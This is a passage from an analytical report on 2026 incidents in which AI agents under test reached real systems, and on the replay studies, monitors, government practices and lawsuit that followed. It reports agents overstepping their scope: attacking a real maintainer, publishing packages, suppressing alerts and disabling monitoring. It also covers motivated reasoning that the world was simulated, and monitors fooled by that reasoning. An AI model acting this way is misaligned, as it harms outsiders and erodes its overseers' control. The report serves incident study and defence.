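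Part of the new evidence came from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these results likely to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly included that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. The comparison is suggestive but not quite fair, because the model had read a prompt from the people running the exercise assuring it that there was no internet, and the copies had not. That assurance gave the model a reason to discount signs to the contrary.

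In a second experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it published the package hardly changed from about 45%. This result is harder to attribute to the model being mistaken about where it was, because correcting that mistake should have changed what it did.

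The encouraging result from July didn't hold up either. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in others, but the original outcome looks lucky.

This doesn't make the July explanation false, and Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. The misconfiguration explains how the models reached strangers' computers, but not why they kept going in runs that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. "Operational failure" was also a convenient description for a company that sells the models. The later assessment is more credible because it is less flattering to Anthropic. The company has also published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents.

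### What gets a model to stop

Anthropic's replays also show that reminding a model of the scope works best when the reminder is recent. When the last thing Mythos 5 had read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, it stopped the behaviour at once in 90% of replays. When it had taken three more turns since reading the reminder, it stopped at once in 40%, and with no reminder it never did. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. The finding is worrying because most testers state the scope only once, at the start of a task that may run to 2,000 actions.

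Telling Mythos 5 plainly that the machine at the other end was on the public internet worked better than giving it hints. After reading the plain statement, it never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 responded to information about whether access was permitted. It had already identified its target as a real company, so a record showing a long-established business made almost no difference: it acted against the company in 69% of replays without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those replays Opus 4.7 read material without changing anything. A note from the operator forbidding access reduced the rate to zero. The original prompt contained nothing about permission, and Opus 4.7 hardly ever raised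 the question itself.

The research model needed a way to end the task if the environment had failed, so Anthropic gave it a command for this and promised that using it would carry no penalty. In replays that began where its target had shut down, the model then gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to use such a command, but it didn't work.

The models in Anthropic's incidents had reached dead ends, except for Mythos 5, which settled on its plan within its first 70 actions. Two had lost their targets, and Opus 4.7 had failed to find the hidden item. Many of OpenAI's agents also had impossible tasks. In an earlier AISI cyber evaluation, which a misconfiguration had made unsolvable, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. A security alert caught the attempt, and it did no damage. Letting a model report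 that it can't solve a task is therefore a safety measure as well as good test design.

However, a model that can leave a test without penalty may also abandon hard tasks it could have solved, and the test will then understate what it can do.

### The UK institute's replays

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in the UK test, where it tried to get malicious code past the maintainer of a real open-source project. AISI had deliberately opened that internet connection, so a false assurance that there was no internet presumably can't be the whole explanation. AISI (2026) published its findings on 23 October, and Järviniemi and colleagues did the detailed work.

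During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary, because it can take in only so much text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and produced such a summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the evaluation and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another AI system simulated the results of its actions so that nothing reached the real internet. In separate copies of this situation, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person and whether it was in scope.

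After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it still carried on. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 replays. The model could evidently work out the right answer when asked, but that answer had little effect on what it did otherwise.

Telling the model not to attack had much more effect than giving it information. When the researchers also added a section with this instruction to the summary, the model attacked in only three of the 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that testers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might give it more weight. Still, a tester planning a hundred runs couldn't rely on an instruction that fails even 3% of the time, because the chance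 of at least one failure would be about 95%.

A plain statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's. The most likely reason is timing. Anthropic's statement was in the last text the model had read, when it had not yet settled on a plan, while AISI's statements were in the summary of a plan that was already well advanced. This would fit the way scope reminders lose their effect after a few turns, but the two incidents also differed in other ways, and nobody has tested this explanation directly.

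The researchers also examined Mythos 5's reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many human developers use such assistants. Sometimes it argued that the exercise must have a solution and no other route was left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. In some answers it treated the year 2026 as a sign that the world was artificial. Every argument the researchers classed as clearly invalid supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" because ordinary confusion should also produce some errors in the other direction.

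Other models had the same gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven that the researchers compared, all but Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

### How much models differ

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July behaviour was a fluke. Each had a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Anthropic had run a similar test for its September assessment. The table shows how often models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's exercises, and how often they took any severely harmful action in Anthropic's test.

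| Model | AISI's exercises | Anthropic's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not included |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not included |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not included |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not included |

Mythos 5 did far worse than the other Claude models in both AISI's and Anthropic's exercises, which is about the firmest result in this research. The other figures depend heavily on how the test works. Mythos 5.1 almost never overstepped in AISI's exercises but did so in a third of Anthropic's. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and its automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. So a rate of 0.3% describes how Mythos 5.1 behaved in one set of scenarios, and it would be rash to assume the same rate in a new one.

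A model can also score low for reasons other than restraint. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver anything, but its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles. A more capable successor with the same attitude might get past those obstacles, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low because the model ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

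Training seems to explain part of the difference. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained only one on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the only way to earn a reward was to accept failure. It released the other version because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, a copy trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is a good reason to think developers can improve a model's judgement, although Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

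### Beyond hacking tests

Anthropic's own results gave some reason to doubt its view in September that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. In simulated software and data engineering tasks that a model couldn't finish within its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Real but milder cases came to light a month later. On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during both evaluations and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a made-up tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The police marked it as spam and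 called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The suspension was sensible, but with it the company effectively admitted that it could not leave these models to judge which parts of the web a test should touch, even though they had no instructions to attack anyone. The suspension also doesn't cover internal use, which often needs the web and is where some of the incidents happened.

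### Two kinds of suspicion

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that they could tell from the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, whether it was reading a prompt from a test or from real use. A model that notices the difference may not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK tests in which Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

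In the 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 correctly believed it was in a test, then treated real people and companies as part of it. This danger is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception might appear harmless during an evaluation and act differently once deployed.

A model that suspects somebody is checking its conduct has a reason to be careful, but one that suspects nobody around it is real may conclude that nothing it does can hurt anyone. A hacking exercise is particularly likely to produce the second suspicion, because the prompt usually describes the scenario, truthfully, as fictional. Many of Anthropic's training tasks also use mock websites, and the company thinks this may incline its models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure.

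The two suspicions also distort test results in opposite directions. In AISI's exercises, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs. Newer Claude models considered this much more often and attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people.

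Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to disregard bad behaviour by a model that has correctly noticed it is in a simulation. The incidents support this advice, because models also claimed to be in a simulation when they were not. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models seemed to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic, where the work was real.

Claude Mythos 5.2 has the best figures so far for staying inside a sandbox. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). It also has some of the highest figures for awareness of being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in a UK test, a pre-release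 version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own measure. An AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during an audit, and a second system judges whether treating the situation as a test shaped a real choice. It judged that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 43% and the 96% measure different things, since a model can consider that it is in a test without acting on the thought.

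The blogger rightly objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness of a test affects a choice, but not in which direction or by how much. The 3.1% forecast for Mythos 5.2 is too low for real use if suspicion of a test usually made the model more cautious, and too high if it usually made the model treat its surroundings as pretend. In its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells the model that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Whether a model suspected a test would be unimportant if it always behaved this way, but nobody has yet shown that any model does.

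### Monitors that read the model's reasons

A monitor can miss what the model misjudges. Anthropic tested this on the Mythos 5 incident, using an AI monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. Monitors that read reasoning are valuable when a model writes down a bad intention, but here the model had written a justification for its actions.

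In August, Anthropic described a newer safeguard, a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In the September assessment, the company found that its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. But the company built them after it knew what to look for, so they may do less well against new kinds of failure.

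In the running example, one copy of the model attempts a network-attack exercise. The test team should list the permitted targets in that copy's prompt and repeat the list whenever the model summarises its work. They should also give it a stop command and check that it works. These steps take little effort, and in the replays they prevented most of the harm. But when deciding whether to open the connection to the download server, the team should assume that the model will ignore both the list and the stop command.

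## Who sets the limits of a test and who answers when they fail?

If a test team can't rely on the model to respect the test's limits, people have to set and enforce them. Somebody must authorise the test, list the systems and people that are off limits, decide what access the model gets and for how long, watch the run, stop it if something goes wrong, and decide whether it can restart.

Who does these jobs would depend on which of the four views of the boundary a company takes. A company that thinks deployment begins at public release may involve its senior reviewers only when a model is nearly ready for customers, and let the research team approve its own hacking exercises. If it thinks deployment begins with internal use, a manager would approve staff access to the model, but the exercise copy in the running example might avoid review because nobody relies on its work. If the boundary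 depends on what the model can reach, the security team would approve every connection, whatever the activity. If a company assesses risk throughout development, someone senior would already be following the model and should hear about the test before it starts.

Any of these arrangements is better than leaving the question open until something goes wrong. On 27 June, on-call staff at OpenAI decided to let a suspicious run continue.

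### The ten practices

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign intelligence and protects national security systems, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) divides the work into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026), the agencies intended the practices especially for models that companies have not yet deployed and models with reduced safeguards, but they may also suit organisations that use agents in ordinary work.

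The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where others write AI, but their advice would be the same without the term. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's "now-preferred term", and NIST and the NSA have also put it in the names of their AI centres. It usually means a system far more capable than any human, but the agencies define an SI agent as little more than a model with software that gives it tools, which would describe many agents already on sale.

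The first practice, **Prepare**, covers technical controls. The agencies want organisations to give agents only the access their tasks need, use an allowlist where possible, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. Agents should get clear instructions about the task's scope and restrictions. Where possible, they should run on single-use machines that can communicate only through intended channels. Much of this matches the Australian guidance. The agencies add that organisations should look for places where an agent could leave something behind, copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. They also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A team that accepts this can't wait until the next review to fix a known weakness, because the agent may find it first.

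Organisations should have people and AI systems attack these controls before relying on them, but they should use AI attackers only where a mistake couldn't harm critical systems. Johnson reads this advice as a warning against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. He also reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies monitor their tests almost entirely with other AI systems, because there is too much data for people to read. The advice is therefore hard to follow literally, but people can still handle the alerts, read a sample of what the monitors passed, and check whether the monitors work.

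The second practice is to prepare people, and it includes drills, partnerships with outside auditors, a way for affected outsiders to report problems, and a scale for judging how severe an incident is. If written rules had classed agents moving through the research network as severe, OpenAI's on-call staff might not have had to decide for themselves on 27 June whether to stop the run. But the agencies list severity scores among the areas that need more work, so for now each organisation has to invent its own.

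Organisations should monitor for unexpected activity, and also test and protect the monitors, because agents can interfere with them. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general has cited an OpenAI report from early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A simple check is to trigger an alert on purpose and see whether anyone responds.

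The next two practices are to collect and analyse evidence, and to shut down the unwanted activity. They can conflict because switching off a machine may destroy the records that would explain what happened, especially if the machine is discarded after one use, while leaving it on gives the agent more time. One solution is to send logs elsewhere throughout the run and, in an emergency, to cut the network connection first. Cutting the connection protects outsiders and keeps the machine's contents available to investigators.

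To recover, organisations should verify and strengthen containment before restarting. In July, agents got through OpenAI's repaired package service within about a day. Verifying containment would mean attacking the repaired environment before letting agents back in.

The agencies also want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they understand the risks. This makes sense for restarting, because an executive can answer for the decision and has time to ask questions, but less sense for stopping. A junior engineer who notices a problem at three in the morning should be able to end the run without finding an executive first, since stopping a test by mistake usually wastes only some time and computing power.

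The last three practices, which concern reporting, are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May, distinguishes a formal report to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety information among developers, researchers, governments and others. A company could share a lot of information through that exchange and still not tell the owner of a damaged server what had happened.

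### What counts as a control incident

The agencies' main term is "control incident", an event in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and, in doing so, breaks limits its operator set to define the task or keep people in control. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

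This definition does not require settling where deployment begins, since an agent can cause a control incident at any stage. The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. An AI system can cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving money, operating machinery or contacting a stranger without permission.

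An action doesn't count as "uninstructed" if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent read. This exclusion helps find causes, because a tricked agent and one that goes beyond its instructions on its own need different fixes, but someone whose files the agent deleted suffers the same loss either way.

Whether an agent exceeded its limits depends largely on what the operator intended. AISI had not told the agents in its July test to leave real people alone. But the definition includes "implicit" limits, so AISI could reasonably treat an attack on a stranger's software project as a breach of an obvious limit, and it declared an incident. In some runs, however, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear to require going beyond the intended scope, so someone could argue that the operator had accidentally instructed the agent to do so.

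Smaller actions are harder to classify. Suppose an agent opens an account on a public website to download a tool. If the scope forbids new accounts, software can detect the breach and raise an alert. If the agent's only instruction is to find a hidden file, staff must work out afterwards what the testers intended, and the testers may be biased towards saying they would have allowed it. An organisation that writes precise scopes will therefore tend to record more incidents than a careless one whose agents behave the same way, and would look worse in a ranking based on incident counts.

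The NSA (2026) made this slightly worse in its announcement of the practices by describing control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". Read literally, that may leave out an agent that takes over only its operator's own servers, a case the full definition covers. The description also refers to the user instead of the operator, and it isn't obvious who the user is when one company tests another's model.

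### A one-page scope for a test

Suppose the developer in the running example asks an outside evaluator to run the network-attack exercise, and the evaluator rents machines from a cloud host. The test will run from 9:00 on Monday to 17:00 on Friday. The three organisations could put the conditions on one page. The table lists these conditions, who should verify each one, and what they might wrongly assume.

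| Condition | Who should verify it | What could go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval:** the developer's head of security and the evaluator's director authorise a test of whether the model can take over a simulated company network | Both signatories | Whether the host permits attack exercises on its machines |
| **Model:** one named version, with its cyber safeguards off | Developer | Whether a more capable version replaces it during the week |
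| **Targets:** 20 simulated machines, listed by address | Evaluator | Whether every address on the list belongs to the test |
| **Off limits:** everything else, including the host's own systems, its other customers and all real people | Host for its systems, evaluator for the agent's instructions | Whether any of the agent's tools can send a message |
| **Network:** downloads from one approved server, a connection to the model, and nothing else | Host, with the evaluator trying to get out from inside | Whether the host or the evaluator was supposed to block everything else |
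| **Credentials:** new keys that expire at 17:00 on Friday | Evaluator | Whether old keys remain on the machines |
| **Watching:** a named person on duty at all hours | Evaluator, by setting off a false alarm | Whether alerts reach that person at night |
| **Stopping:** any of the three may end the run, and must do so if the agent contacts a person, makes an unlisted connection, or runs unmonitored for ten minutes | All three, in a rehearsal | Whether programs keep running after the model stops |
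| **Restarting:** both signatories agree in writing once they know the cause | Developer and evaluator | Whether anyone has attacked the repaired environment |
| **Outsiders:** the evaluator tells affected people within 24 hours, and the developer pays for the clean-up | Developer | Whether the logs are good enough to show who they are |

The network condition is probably the most likely to fail. The host may supply the machines and leave its customer to write the network rules. The evaluator may believe the host blocks outside traffic by default. The developer may then write a prompt telling the model it has no internet access, because the host and the evaluator both seem to have handled the restriction. Something like this led to Anthropic's incidents. Anyone involved can check in a few minutes by trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine, and can repeat the check whenever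 the configuration changes.

If the evaluator doesn't run the approved download server, the test involves a fourth organisation, which may not know about it. That organisation should agree to the test as well.

The requirement to watch the test is expensive to meet, and the evaluator will be tempted to cut it. Staff working eight hours a day would cover 40 of the test's 104 hours and leave four 16-hour nights unattended. The worst of the Hugging Face break-in took less than 13 hours, so one unattended night could be long enough for serious damage.

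Each organisation can stop something different. The developer can cut off the model, but programs that the agent has already started may keep running. The evaluator can end those programs, unless the agent has taken control of the machine. The host can disconnect the machine whatever is running on it, but it won't want to disconnect equipment that other customers are using. At the NIST workshop, Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommended that organisations prepare a decision tree beforehand, showing what they can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. He also recommended listing every account and key that software uses, which should reveal any old credentials on the machines.

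Splitting the work among three organisations makes it easier for each to blame another. In May, US and allied agencies published guidance warning that agents can make it difficult to trace decisions or assign responsibility (summarised in Covington's *CISA Releases Guidance on the Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026)). NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, and does not mention evaluators or cloud hosts. For now, the organisations have to settle who answers for what in their contract, and the people an agent might harm have no part in negotiating it.

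### Finding out why an agent did it

A good scope shows which condition failed, but it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Soon after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed a way to find out, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Companies would keep systematic records of cases where agents clearly acted against the intentions of their developers or users, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead these investigations, or at least review them thoroughly. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had already counted 44 incidents at four companies.

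Investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning changed. They would ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether they colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, checking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause or only the symptom.

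METR thinks investigators need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They should have complete transcripts or the test environment itself, and be able to interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. A more thorough investigation would involve leaving out parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. All this could take weeks or months, so METR suggests quicker, narrower investigations to establish the basic facts.

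METR and Redwood Research got much less than this when they investigated the July incident, and they couldn't run the research model themselves. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI's own review to learn what role training played.

Anthropic revised its explanation of its own incidents largely after replaying them, which is good evidence that running the models matters. But Anthropic did that work itself, and outsiders shouldn't have to depend on a company's willingness to do it.

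People also disagree about who should investigate. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known nonprofits and research organisations, including METR and Redwood, and ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms are used to working out how an intruder got in and what the intruder took, which is what a victim most needs to know, but they probably have less experience of tracing a model's behaviour to its training. A serious incident may need both kinds of investigator. Somebody other than the developer should set their questions, so that the investigation covers how well the developer's safeguards worked.

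### What outsiders are owed

The people whose systems an agent reaches have not agreed to any scope and may not know that a test is under way. Hugging Face saw the July break-in as an attack by an unknown intruder, and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

Hugging Face had a security team, but other outsiders have fewer resources, and some may never understand what happened to them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, mention an old wiki that OpenAI's agents used for messages and a software repository that agents attacked to try to upload malware. The owner of a neglected wiki would probably take strange new pages for spam, as the Philadelphia police did with Claude's false tip. The organisations that Anthropic contacted after its July review had not noticed anything.

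People can't report an intrusion they haven't noticed, so a channel for outsiders to report problems has limited value. The operator has to search its own records and contact the people affected. It should explain what the agent did, hand over the relevant logs, delete any data the agent copied and help repair the damage. A volunteer who maintains free software, for example, should not have to spend a week checking it because someone else's test went wrong.

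The practices are voluntary, so they give outsiders no right to any of this. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that they leave victims dangerously exposed. A victim can still go to court under ordinary law, but needs to know whom to sue and what the agent did, and the operator usually holds that evidence. Lawmakers therefore have a practical reason to make operators keep records and notify victims, even if they leave compensation to the courts.

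### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. In August his office had announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and in late September it had served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

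The suit relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* rejects talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, deliberately removed the protections that its released models have, and tested them without proper oversight in a flawed environment. It also alleges that OpenAI then ignored or missed signs that agents had got out. The state considers the company's conduct a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer on the internet.

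The state also alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public when it assured them that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. According to the complaint, the company also broke its own internal policies. Bonta wants the court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

The state also makes an allegation that extends well beyond July. It writes that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. It makes little sense to compare it with METR's 44 incidents at four companies, since the two counts may use different definitions and cover different periods.

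OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, an account that is hard to reconcile with the state's claim that the company stonewalled it.

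Pusateri was answering reporters, so his statement isn't a full legal defence. He is right that Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, but this may help the state as much as OpenAI. If every major developer knew that agents under test might behave this way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI could reply that if even its most careful competitors failed, the precautions that would have worked were not yet standard. The agencies' October practices could also help either side. They build on existing cybersecurity advice, such as giving each system only the access it needs, and OpenAI's shared login plainly departed from that advice. But the agencies also write that these incidents raise "novel considerations", which OpenAI's lawyers will presumably quote in its defence.

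How OpenAI learned of its loss of control is also in dispute. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned from Hugging Face. In its August report, OpenAI said it learned from its own security alert on 19 July. By either account, the company found out several days after the attack.

The suit doesn't seem to depend on whether the July run was a test or a deployment. The state calls it testing throughout, and its nuisance claim is based on the danger to the public, so that claim doesn't require OpenAI to have released anything. Its deception claim is partly about OpenAI's promises about its tests. Calling the run a test helps the state in one way, because the safeguards were off for that reason. A claim that required deployment would have been much harder to make, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. California's AI law did not cover the break-in,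 which may be why the state used older and broader laws.

OpenAI's better arguments are probably about scale. A judge might accept that the company was careless with Hugging Face and still doubt that its testing endangers the public at large. The state answers that the known attacks may be only a small part of the total, but to show this it needs details it says OpenAI has withheld. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, and the remedies named in the complaint's title do not include damages for victims. A victory for the state would mainly protect people whom future tests might affect.

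### Voluntary practices or binding rules

One argument for voluntary practices is that governments can produce them quickly and change them easily. The three agencies published theirs less than three months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and they expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details. A law that required particular network controls in October might have been out of date by the spring. Legislators would also find it hard to specify what each organisation must do while NIST is still working that out.

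Supporters can also argue that companies speak more freely when they aren't afraid of punishment. A complaint against OpenAI now cites the company's own figure of more than 80 incidents. Other developers will have noticed, and some may keep fewer records or define an incident more narrowly. This is a serious drawback, because nobody can learn from incidents that companies avoid recording.

However, voluntary disclosure doesn't seem to have worked well here even before the suit. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. A company can ignore a voluntary practice, and the pressure to do so can be strong when competitors are moving quickly.

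The best argument for binding rules is that the people who bear the risk have no say in the test. A volunteer maintaining free software can't avoid being contacted by a stranger's agent, whereas a customer who distrusts a company's safety practices can buy from someone else. The complaint's objection to the public paying to protect itself from "unsafe experiments" is similar. Developers save money by testing with weak controls while outsiders pay for some of the failures, so developers will tend to spend too little on prevention unless somebody makes them cover those costs.

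Lawmakers can combine guidance with binding duties. Guidance suits sandboxes and monitors because they change quickly. A duty to write down the scope of a test, name the person responsible, keep the logs and tell affected outsiders would hardly change as models improve, and it would cost little compared with the tests. The loss of candour is a harder problem, but a law could protect reports of near-misses from use in court while still allowing suits over actual harm. US aviation has a similar arrangement, under which pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes can avoid some penalties.

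Without such a law, courts will probably set the standard case by case, after the damage is done. The voluntary practices may then matter in court even though they aren't binding. OpenAI couldn't have followed them in July because they didn't exist, but a company whose agents break into someone's server next year will have to explain to a judge why it ignored published advice from three government agencies.
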